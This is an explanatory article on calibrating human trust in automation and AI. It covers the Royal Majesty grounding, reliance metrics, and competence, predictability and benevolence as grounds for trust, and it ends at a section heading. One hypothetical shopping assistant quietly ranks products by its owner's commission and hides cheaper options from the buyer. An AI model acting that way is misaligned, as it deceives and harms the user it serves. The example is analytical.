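# Trust calibration between people and automated agents: competence, predictability and benevolence

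## Basic terms and the two frameworks

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an agent and how much the agent deserves that trust. The agent may be another person, but most of the research concerns machines such as autopilots, factory controllers, car navigation systems and, more recently, robots and conversational AI. The subject belongs to human factors research, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with technical systems. It developed there because operators of ships, aircraft and industrial plants came to supervise equipment they could not fully understand. These operators must still decide when to let the equipment run and when to step in, and trust guides much of that decision.

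### Two failures in opposite directions

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that became a standard reference for the field, opens with cases in which people relied on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a navigation system that had stopped working properly. Operators in paper mills refused to use automatic controllers despite their benefits.

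The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes out, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using speed and compass heading but doesn't account for wind and current. The autopilot wasn't programmed to detect the switch, so it kept steering by the estimates. Wind and sea carried the ship slowly west, and at 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The times in the NTSB's record show that the ship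 drifted for more than 33 hours, not the 24 that Lee and See report.

The officers had many chances to notice. The receiver's small screen showed codes for an invalid satellite position and for dead reckoning, but it was in the chart room behind the main console, and the audible warning lasted one second. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the plot could not reveal the error. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and did not use it to check the GPS. When he could not find a buoy that marked the shipping lane, he told the captain he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lane do not normally see,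 then blue and white water dead ahead, and he did not act on either report. The system had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded that a second source of position was unnecessary.

Trust was only part of the cause. The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance" first, then poor training, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's inaction. One design fault was in the alarm the officers counted on, which compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. *On Your Watch*, an analysis of the same grounding, argues that automation changes the task people do and creates new ways to make errors. A more suspicious crew would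 probably have caught the fault, but a better alarm would have too.

The evidence on the paper mills comes from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of computerised workplaces. Lee and See quote one operator from the study who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable away from those signs. Computers replaced them with symbols on a screen. According to *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a review of Zuboff's book, workers at the pulp mills went through a "crisis of trust", wondering what the symbols really meant and what pressing a button accomplished. Some rejected the automated controllers, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* describes operators who learned to rely on the computer completely. The mills are therefore a less clear example of rejection than Lee and See's single sentence about them suggests.

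Lee and See take the terms for the two failures, misuse and disuse, from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, typically because the person has unknowingly violated an assumption the automation depends on. On the Royal Majesty, the assumption was that the coordinates came from satellites. The term does not imply malice. Disuse is rejecting automation when one should rely on it. Lee and See mostly treat reliance as a choice between on and off, but they admit that this is a simplification, because real automation has many modes and people can rely on it by degrees.

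### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Misuse and disuse describe what people do, but explaining why they do it takes a few more terms. Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which covers both the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and its autopilot. An agent is a person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. If the outcome is certain, or the person does not depend on the agent, trust is irrelevant. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act or following its advice.

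Trust does not work identically with people and machines, although a single definition for both is convenient. Lee and See cite an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. One group of trials offered an automatic controller as the partner, while in the other condition participants believed the partner was a fellow operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump. Participants' trust was more closely related to their decision to delegate when they knew the partner was a machine. When they believed the partner was human, the decision also depended on how they thought others saw them, and those who thought they seemed untrustworthy delegated more. The experimenters suggested that people feel solely responsible when working with a machine but share responsibility when working with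 a person.

Earlier writers defined trust in different ways. Rotter (1967) defined it as an expectancy that one can rely on another's word, and Kramer (1999) as a state of perceived vulnerability. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) gave the most widely used definition, the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party".

Lee and See sorted these definitions with a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a watch officer on the Royal Majesty might believe that the GPS receiver has given good positions for years. He evaluates that belief, partly by judgement and partly by feeling, and forms the attitude that he can count on the receiver. He then intends to plot the next position from it and leave the Loran-C alone,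 and does so if circumstances allow.

Mayer and his co-authors place trust at the third step, intention, because they consider accepting risk essential to it. In their view, someone who thinks well of a colleague but would never leave anything in that colleague's hands does not yet trust them. Lee and See place trust at the second step, attitude, because whether an attitude leads to action also depends on workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the automation on and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. A researcher who defines trust as the intention to rely, or as reliance itself, mixes these influences into the measure and cannot tell whether an operator turned off a controller out of distrust or because they expected to do better alone.

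The separation is less clean in practice. Kantowitz and colleagues (1997), whom Lee and See also cite, found that a car navigation aid's errors reduced both drivers' reliance and their trust more in a familiar city, where the drivers were confident of finding their own way. Self-confidence seems to affect trust itself and not only the reliance that follows.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, argue that the two definitions differ mainly in vocabulary. What Lee and See call trust is close to what Mayer and his co-authors call perceived trustworthiness. In both accounts, the person weighs that perception against the risks of the situation and forms an intention. This reading is persuasive, and it means the choice of definition depends largely on purpose. The attitude is the better choice for calibration because it is the part of the process that should match the agent's actual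 qualities. The intention should also reflect the alternatives, the stakes and the time available.

People can trust an automated system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Wisniewski and colleagues describe a driver who says they trust a navigation system's choice of route at rush hour but stays on the usual road. The reverse happened in the pulp mills Zuboff studied, where, according to The Christian Science Monitor, computerisation left some workers dependent on a machine they did not trust. They relied on it because they now did their work through it.

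In experiments, a question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures the attitude, while a count of how often participants follow the AI's advice measures reliance. The count reflects trust only if the experimenter has controlled the other influences on reliance. Misuse can therefore occur without overtrust, meaning trust above what the agent deserves. A driver may judge an outdated navigation system quite accurately and still follow it when the usual road would be better, because they have too little confidence in their own sense of the traffic.

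### From Sheridan to the 2015 review

Researchers borrowed the idea of trust in machines from the study of trust between people. The engineer Thomas Sheridan argued in 1975 that trust might govern how people deal with automation, just as it governs how they deal with each other. In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) revisits his early paper on military command and control systems, which proposed seven attributes of trust. Five describe the machine: its statistical reliability, its usefulness, its robustness when the task varies, how understandable it is, and whether it indicates what it will do next. The other two, familiarity and dependence, describe the user's relation to it. The two later reviews in effect split this list, one concentrating on what people trust in a machine and the other on why their trust varies.

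From 1987 onwards, Bonnie Muir developed the idea behind calibration, that trust in a machine should correspond to its capabilities. Muir adopted a theory of close personal relationships in which trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, and expected trust in machines to grow in the same order. In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Neville Moray found that trust could develop in the reverse order. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a good deal of faith in it, before they had seen how it performed.

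Meanwhile, John Lee and Moray ran experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. It was a microworld, a simplified simulation that keeps the essential features of a real system. In work published in 1992, they identified performance, process and purpose as the bases of trust in automation, and had participants rate their trust on a separate scale for each. In 1994 they added self-confidence to their account of how operators choose between manual and automatic control. Operators who were confident in themselves and doubted the automatic controller tended to use manual control, while those with little self-confidence tended to use the controller.

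By the early 2000s the literature had grown quickly and its findings seemed to contradict one another. Lee and See wrote their review to reconcile them, drawing on research about couples, companies and whole societies as well as studies of operators. Much of their explanation was that trust is only one influence on reliance, so the results of studies that differed in workload or in operators' confidence need not agree.

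Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, worked more systematically. They searched for research from January 2002 to June 2013 and included only experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal and the researchers measured how trust, or some behaviour related to trust, varied with another factor. That left 101 papers containing 127 studies. These criteria give the review a firmer experimental base than its predecessor, but they exclude accident investigations and workplace observation, the kinds of evidence behind the Royal Majesty and paper mill examples. They also allow measures of behaviour as well as attitude, so not all the studies measure trust in Lee and See's sense. The search ended years before conversational AI came into wide use.

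### Three grounds and three layers

The two reviews are easy to confuse because they share a main title and each offers three terms. Lee and See's terms name the kinds of information about the agent on which trust is based: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Hoff and Bashir's terms name layers at which trust varies. Dispositional trust comes from the person's lasting tendencies, situational trust from the circumstances, and learned trust from knowledge of the system.

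Any case of trust can be described using both frameworks. The Royal Majesty's officers had learned to trust their GPS receiver mostly from its performance. They had a weaker grasp of its process; the NTSB thought they probably did not know the limits of the alarm they relied on. Lee and See's grounds help show what the officers did not understand about the system. Hoff and Bashir's layers would help explain why a newly hired officer, or the same officer on a busier night, might have trusted it more or less.

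The frameworks also overlap. Lee and See's model includes a person's predisposition to trust, as well as culture and organisation, but they observed that very little research on automation had examined these factors. Hoff and Bashir organised such differences into a separate structure and had another decade of experiments to draw on. Their layers can explain how much someone trusts a system, but judging whether the system deserves that trust requires returning to what it does, how it works and what it is for.

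"Competence, predictability and benevolence" is a plain-language summary of the grounds for trust, and neither review uses this list. The closest published list is ability, integrity and benevolence, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See match to performance, process and purpose. Competence corresponds to performance and benevolence to purpose. Predictability fits less neatly because Lee and See list it under performance, but a person can also predict a machine by understanding how it works, which belongs to process.

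## What it means for trust to match an agent's abilities

A person can trust an agent the right amount on average and still trust it at the wrong moments. Lee and See therefore describe how well trust matches ability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See illustrate calibration, the overall match between trust and capability, with a graph of a person's trust (vertical axis) against the automation's capability (horizontal axis). Trust equals capability on the diagonal. Points above it are overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it are undertrust, which may lead to disuse. The horizontal axis is also labeled "trustworthiness", as if capability were all that makes an agent trustworthy. This simplification does little harm for a GPS receiver, but a highly capable agent that worked against its user would be far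 to the right on the graph and still deserve little trust.

Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability correspond to only small differences in trust. On the graph, the line through the judgements of a person with poor resolution is flatter than the diagonal and may cross it at one point. The person's trust is calibrated at that point, but they undertrust more capable agents and overtrust less capable ones.

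Trust can be specific to a system's functions and to moments in time. When functional specificity is high, a person's trust reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes; when it is low, trust reflects the system as a whole. When temporal specificity is high, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by the situation. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can err in snowy landscapes, where experienced photographers often override it. The officers of the Royal Majesty had low temporal specificity because their trust matched the GPS receiver's long record but did not fall when the receiver lost its signal.

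### A worked example

Suppose an assistant handles three equally common types of task. It is right 95% of the time on the first type, 80% on the second and 55% on the third, for an average of 76.7%. A user working alone is right 75% of the time on every type.

One user expects the assistant to be right 77% of the time, whatever the task. That is almost exactly its average, so this user's trust is calibrated overall. The user would score 75% alone, so they always rely on the assistant and score 76.7%, which is barely better. Another user can tell the three types of task apart, accepts the assistant's answers on the first two and does the third without help. This user scores 83.3%, the average of 95%, 80% and 75%.

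A user can tell the types apart without accurate estimates. Someone who rated the assistant at 99%, 90% and 70% would overtrust it on every type and still score 83.3%, because each estimate falls on the correct side of 75%. A user who rated it at 78%, 77% and 76% would have a separate opinion about each type, and so functionally specific trust, but with such poor resolution that they would rely on the assistant for everything.

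The benefit of distinguishing the three types also depends on the user's own ability. Someone who is right only half the time gains nothing from it, because they should rely on the assistant for all three. Someone who is right 85% of the time, and trusts the assistant at 77% on every type, never uses it and scores 85%. They could reach 88.3% by accepting its answers on the first type.

### Measuring the match

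The most direct way to measure calibration is to ask people how much they trust a system and compare their answers with its performance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this with 418 people in the UK in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. For each case, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these judgements and the AI's performance. Participants found it hard to separate the three judgements, so a "trust" rating in a study like this may be little more than an estimate of accuracy.

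Other experimenters observe decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice, 20 of which used a two-step procedure: the participant answers, sees the AI's advice and may then revise the answer. This allows two simple counts, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out as formulas:

- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions
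- Switch fraction = decisions the participant changed to match the AI ÷ decisions on which the two initially disagreed

Eight of the 22 studies used each count. Neither count reflects whether the advice was right, and the agreement fraction also includes answers the participant would have given anyway.

To tell good reliance from bad, researchers have to score responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Ten studies in the review used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance, measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the correct answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept the correct answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

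The table applies both measures to the worked example, assuming that each task has two possible answers and that the user's errors are independent of the assistant's. Under these assumptions, 57% of the disagreements between the user and the assistant fall on the first two task types.

| User's strategy | Accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works alone | 75.0% | 0% | 100% |
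| Always follows the assistant | 76.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows it in 57% of disagreements, chosen at random | 75.9% | 57% | 43% |
| Follows it on the first two types only | 83.3% | 76% | 64% |

If a person follows the assistant's advice equally often whether it is good or bad, the two percentages add up to 100. A higher total means the person is telling good advice from bad to some extent. A rise in only one percentage may only mean that the person has become more or less willing to follow advice.

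In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made participants better at accepting correct advice (relative AI reliance) than explanations based on the features of the case. They also made participants worse at resisting incorrect advice (relative self-reliance) than no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem. Adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations' effect on following advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. If most of the advice is correct, following more of it raises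 the overall score without improving judgement.

### Judging the outcome or the strategy

The last user in the table scores well below 100% on both measures, despite making the best possible use of what they know. They can recognise the type of task, but can't tell in which individual cases the assistant will fail.

Fok and Weld call measures of this kind outcome-graded, because they classify reliance as appropriate or inappropriate by whether the advice turned out to be right. In one of their examples, a person is 60% accurate and an AI is 99.999% accurate. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on the one occasion it fails, an outcome-graded measure classifies this as inappropriate. In another example, two loan applications have identical details and receive the same AI advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the advice is then graded appropriate in one case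 and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

The alternative is strategy-graded reliance, which counts reliance as appropriate when a person accepts advice from an AI that they should expect to perform better than they would. What they should expect depends on what they know. If they know only past records, their best strategy is to always choose the party with the higher average. If they also know details of the case, they can decide case by case, as with the photographer in the snow. The recommendation itself can also guide the choice. For example, if a cautious system rarely raises false alarms, its user can accept the alarms and examine only the negative results.

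Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. The benchmark is the average payoff of these choices. The baseline is the average payoff of always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher. In the worked example, the benchmark is 83.3% and the baseline is 76.7%, so choosing between the answers case by case can add at most 6.7 percentage points.

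Guo and colleagues then split the gap between a real person's score and the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. It is the difference between the benchmark and the score a rational decision-maker would get if forced to follow the AI as often as the person did. Discrimination loss is the rest of the gap, and comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. They express both losses as fractions of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark.

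The user whose trust is 77% in every case follows the assistant in all disagreements, when they should follow it in only 57% of them, so their whole shortfall is reliance loss. The user who follows it in a random 57% of disagreements has the right reliance level, so their whole shortfall of 7.4 points is discrimination loss. Advising the second user to trust the assistant more or less would not help.

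The split changes how to interpret at least one well-known experiment. Bansal and colleagues gave participants questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and the experimenters suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the AI more than was optimal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. The main estimate probably exaggerates this loss, because it assumes a rational decision-maker with near-perfect knowledge of how each question turned out. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark.

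### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

People's stated trust in an agent only moderately predicts what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system were more likely to follow its advice, but the correlation was 0.425, so their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Reported reliance was lower among participants who made more use of the underlying evidence and higher among those who made more use of the system's explanations.

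Workload, self-confidence and the other influences on reliance explain part of the gap between trust and reliance. Another part arises because questionnaires usually measure trust in a system in general, while each decision to rely on it concerns a single case. Someone might trust an assistant highly overall but reject its answer on a subject they know well. That would weaken the correlation between trust and reliance, even though people whose trust is functionally specific should make such decisions.

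Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. Their final answers then match the system's whether or not they relied on it, so agreement can be misleading. A high trust rating is therefore weak evidence of appropriate reliance.

### When relying on an imperfect agent is right

Most of these measures leave out the time and effort that checking takes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how thoroughly to verify the result. A quick check finds obvious errors, while a deeper one may require redoing the calculation or consulting an expert. If the worker finds an error, they must also redo the task.

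A simplified version of this reasoning gives a rule. Checking is worthwhile when

error rate × share of errors the check catches × (cost of an uncaught error − cost of redoing the task)

is greater than the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches every error, redoing the task takes 20 minutes, and an uncaught error costs 60 minutes later. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes, less than it costs. The user should accept the answers unchecked, even though one in twenty will be wrong. If the assistant is wrong 45% of the time, checking saves 18 minutes and is worth doing.

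Now suppose that an uncaught error wastes ten hours. Even with the 5% error rate, checking saves an average of 29 minutes, so the user should check, although the assistant is as trustworthy as before. Higher stakes do not change the better choice if the user can only accept the answer or do the task alone, and an error does the same harm whoever makes it. They matter when the user has another option, such as checking, or when some errors are much worse than others.

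*PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, models these influences separately. Its simulated user accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, stakes and how much effort they have left. The simulation sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday topics. When the stakes are zero, the user accepts everything. These are modelling choices, not evidence of how people behave, but they show why a trust score alone is a poor predictor of how often someone will check.

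Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency, or insufficient monitoring of automation, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Attending to the manual tasks may be sensible if the automation rarely fails, so a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often the operator checked the automation with how often they should have.

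*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes that comparison for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. It assigns a penalty to the way participants divided their attention. By this standard, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. The best pattern of monitoring in the model was the same regardless of the automation's reliability, whereas the checking rule above requires more checking of a less reliable agent. Optimal monitoring evidently depends on how a model weights attention and missed failures.

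When an AI agent carries out a long task, its errors can build on one another. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right has only a 21% chance of completing 30 independent steps without an error. Checking only at the end may mean starting again, but checking every step removes much of the benefit of delegating. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time to complete a task correctly, including time spent finding and repairing errors. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time on average with the checkpoints. The test did not compare them with other intermediate checkpoints, so it is better evidence for checking along the way than for the exact positions the model chose.

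The effort needed to check an answer also depends on what the agent provides. Fok and Weld use the example of an AI that reports whether a maze has a route to the exit. Without more information, a person must solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI draws the route, the person can check it in moments by following it. A faulty route doesn't show that the maze has no route to the exit, since another one may exist.

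### Objections to calibration as a goal

Lee and See's diagonal requires trust and capability to share a scale. A trust rating of five out of seven has no obvious equivalent in accuracy, and accuracy is only one measure of capability. If five lesions in a hundred are melanomas, a program that labels every lesion harmless is 95% accurate but finds no melanomas. The same trust rating can therefore be too high by one measure and too low by another. Ventura and colleagues compared participants' judgements with several benchmarks, including accuracy, the share of melanoma predictions that were right and the share of melanomas the AI found.

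Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking people for the probability that the agent will succeed at a defined task. They can also study resolution without a common scale by testing whether trust rises and falls with capability. Guo and colleagues use payoff as the scale, which also shows when an error matters. If the person and the AI are equally uninformed, for instance, any level of reliance gives much the same result. But payoff measures the quality of decisions rather than trust as an attitude. The objection therefore limits what a trust questionnaire can establish but leaves the idea of appropriate reliance largely intact.

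A harder objection to answer is that nobody may know the agent's capability. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration suits "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all the options or even what they want to achieve. Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The accuracy of the recommendation is little evidence of whether the hiker decided well.

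They argue that calibration requires a way to know whether the AI's output is correct, a stable standard for judging it, and a fixed set of goals and alternatives. The hiker lacked at least a fixed set of alternatives, since waiting, turning back or asking someone experienced were also possible. An AI may also change what its user believes or wants, and therefore the standard the user applies when judging it.

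In Lee and See's terms, part of the hiker's mistake was a failure of functional specificity, because the tool deserved trust about distance and the hiker extended that trust to safety. Judging reliance by the strategy behind it also helps with unfamiliar tasks, because it requires a reasonable expectation, not knowledge of the outcome. A person can use the agent's record on similar tasks, and rely on the agent less or check more when the similarity is doubtful. This reply weakens as tasks become less like anything in the record. It also doesn't help the hiker decide whether to choose a path at all. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help people with that larger decision, though they admit that judging the quality of a decision process is difficult. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

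A further objection is that calibration puts the burden of adjustment on the user, who must learn to trust the machine according to whatever capability it has. Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, write that more capable and interactive AI has challenged the older picture of a person supervising a machine in a well-defined task. Chiou and John Lee, a co-author of the 2004 review, have also argued that designers should aim for responsivity, in which the automation adjusts to the people working with it. On this view, trust develops through an exchange in which people also influence the automation, and the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than reliability.

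The criticism applies to experiments that hold a system fixed and evaluate only the user, but less to Lee and See's review, which treats appropriate trust as a guide for design as well as training. An agent that pauses for confirmation at well-chosen points, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues, already spares its user from deciding when to check. Responsivity would go further, but it is another quality that an agent may lack, so people would still need to judge whether the agent will adjust to them when their goals conflict with the ones it is pursuing.

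## Competence, predictability and benevolence as grounds for trust

Most measures of calibration treat an agent's trustworthiness as one quantity, usually its accuracy. But people also base their trust on whether they can predict what the agent will do next and whether they believe it serves their interests or someone else's.

Competence is the agent's ability to do a particular task, and it may not carry over to other tasks. Predictability is how well a person can anticipate what the agent will do. Benevolence is the agent's orientation towards the interests of the person who trusts it. For a machine, this usually means the aims its makers built in, whether or not the machine itself can mean well. Competence and benevolence are qualities of the agent, but predictability also depends on the person, since an engineer may easily anticipate what a controller will do when a new operator cannot.

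### One ground without the others

Suppose a transcription program gets 98% of words right but makes its mistakes at random, occasionally leaving out the word "not". It is competent on average, but a reader can't tell which sentences need checking. A kitchen scale that always reads 10% too high is inaccurate, but a cook who knows this can divide each reading by 1.1 to get the right weight.

A shopping assistant might be competent and predictable and still serve someone other than the buyer. Suppose it always finds, within seconds, the suitable product that pays its owner the highest commission. A buyer who judged it by its speed and by whether the products worked would have no complaint. The assistant harms the buyer by leaving out cheaper products, which the buyer never learns about. Greater competence at finding whatever earns commission makes the assistant worse for the buyer. Predictability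 still helps, because someone who knows how the assistant ranks products can use it to see what exists and then compare prices elsewhere.

### How the earlier lists correspond

Researchers drew similar distinctions for trust between people before anyone applied them to machines. The sociologist Bernard Barber (1983) described trust as the expectations that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will perform their roles competently, and that they will meet their fiduciary responsibilities, which sometimes means putting another person's interests before their own.

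Bonnie Muir applied to machines a theory of close relationships by the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985). Its three stages are predictability, the consistency of a partner's past acts; dependability, a judgement about what kind of person the partner is; and faith, which goes beyond the available evidence. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's list, integrity means following principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. The table shows how Lee and See matched these accounts to their own three terms.

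| Framework | What the agent does | How it works | Why it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber (1983) | Technical competence | Persistence | Fiduciary responsibility |
| Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| Lee and See (2004) | Performance | Process | Purpose |

The entries in a column are only rough equivalents. Barber's persistence includes the expectation that natural laws will continue to hold, which has little to do with integrity. Lee and See's "purpose" combines whether people are using the automation as its designers intended with whether it has a positive orientation towards the person relying on it. A buyer using the shopping assistant is using it as its designers intended, although it isn't on the buyer's side.

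Muir's 1994 model combines Barber and Rempel differently, in a table with Barber's expectations as rows and Rempel's stages as columns. A person can therefore have faith in a machine's competence, expecting it to remain dependable in future, or faith in its responsibility. Faith in this model is confidence that goes beyond the evidence, and it can concern any quality. Lee and See's scheme matches faith with benevolence, which would suggest that faith is specifically a belief that the machine is well-meaning.

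Predictability is the hardest ground to classify. Rempel and his co-authors made it the first stage of trust, and Lee and See treat that stage as similar to ability. But the kitchen scale shows that a device can have one without the other. Lee and See's own definition lists predictability under performance, but when they sort 14 earlier accounts of trust, they put one author's "predictability" and another pair's "consistency" under process. Of those 14 accounts, 13 include something they class as performance, 13 include something they class as purpose, and only nine include something they class as process. Researchers have agreed much more widely on ability and intentions as grounds for trust than on any other ground.

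Predictability is hard to classify partly because a person can predict an agent from its record, which falls under performance, or from its mechanism, which falls under process. A record is a good guide only while conditions stay the same, but knowing the mechanism can also help a person predict what the agent will do in new conditions. The Royal Majesty's officers relied on their GPS receiver's record, but someone who understood how it switched to dead reckoning could have predicted the drift.

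### Inferring one ground from another

People rarely have direct evidence about all three grounds, so they use what they know about one to judge the others. According to Lee and See, a person who watches what automation does can infer how it works, and from that, what its designers intended. A person can also reason in the other direction, from the designers' intentions to how the automation works, and then to how it is likely to perform.

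A driver whose car has kept to its lane on fifty motorway trips might conclude that the car must be following the painted lines, and then that its makers designed the system for roads with clear markings. A driver who starts with the manual can reason in the other direction. If the makers designed the system for motorways, it probably depends on clear markings, so it may fail on a country lane. If these inferences are correct, they give the driver's trust more functional specificity than the record alone would.

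Inferring an agent's mechanism from its record can also go wrong, because different mechanisms can produce the same record. The car's fifty trips in traffic might have looked the same if it had been following the vehicle ahead. Inferring purpose from mechanism is no safer, since a ranking method that puts popular products first may be meant to help buyers find good ones or to help the seller clear its stock.

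Inferring a device's performance from its purpose can also mislead people. Lee and See cite work by Nass and Moon (2000) in which people thought that a television set labelled as a specialist, for example one showing only news, provided better content than a generalist set, apparently because of the label.

An experiment by Muir and Neville Moray suggests that operators also reason about the cause of a fault. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), they found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same system. This pattern makes sense if people think that functions of one component share a cause of failure, although the experimenters observed only people's trust and not their reasoning.

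Lee and See distinguish two ways inferences can undermine trust. An inference may conflict with what the person observes, as when a driver who thinks the car follows painted lines sees it drift across one. Inferences may also conflict with each other. For example, they cite Gabarro (1978), who found that a mismatch between the intentions managers conveyed and their actions was particularly damaging. They also cite Sitkin and Roth (1993), who argued that enforcing procedures may not build trust in an organisation if the underlying concern is about values. Similarly, making a shopping assistant more reliable would not reassure a buyer who had learned about the commissions.

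### Is trust on one ground fragile?

Lee and See argue that trust can be quite stable when it rests on several grounds and volatile when it rests on one. They add, following Rempel and colleagues, that trust based on an understanding of an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on its reliability. For example, a person has more reason to excuse a friend's missed appointment as an accident if they trust the friend's intentions than if they know only that the friend has always been punctual.

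The claim is plausible, but the research that Lee and See cite for it is mainly about trust between people. They extend it to machines to explain why trust in automation sometimes survives faults and sometimes collapses. Yet the trust of the Royal Majesty's officers rested mostly on one ground and still outlasted the loss of the GPS signal. Trust with a narrow basis may be fragile once people notice contrary evidence, but it can last indefinitely if they don't.

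Trust that seems to rest on three grounds can depend on one body of evidence. For example, a driver might infer how a lane-keeping system works from its record, then infer its purpose from that supposed mechanism. A single surprising failure could overturn all of the driver's trust. The three grounds give more support when the evidence for them comes from separate sources, such as a long record, a description of how the system works and knowledge of how its maker earns money.

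Stable trust can still be poorly calibrated. A user who is convinced that an assistant means well may keep excusing errors that ought to reduce their trust in its competence. For trust to be well calibrated, new evidence should change it on the ground the evidence concerns. Wrong answers should first reduce trust in competence, while hidden commissions should first affect trust in benevolence.

### The pasteurisation plant

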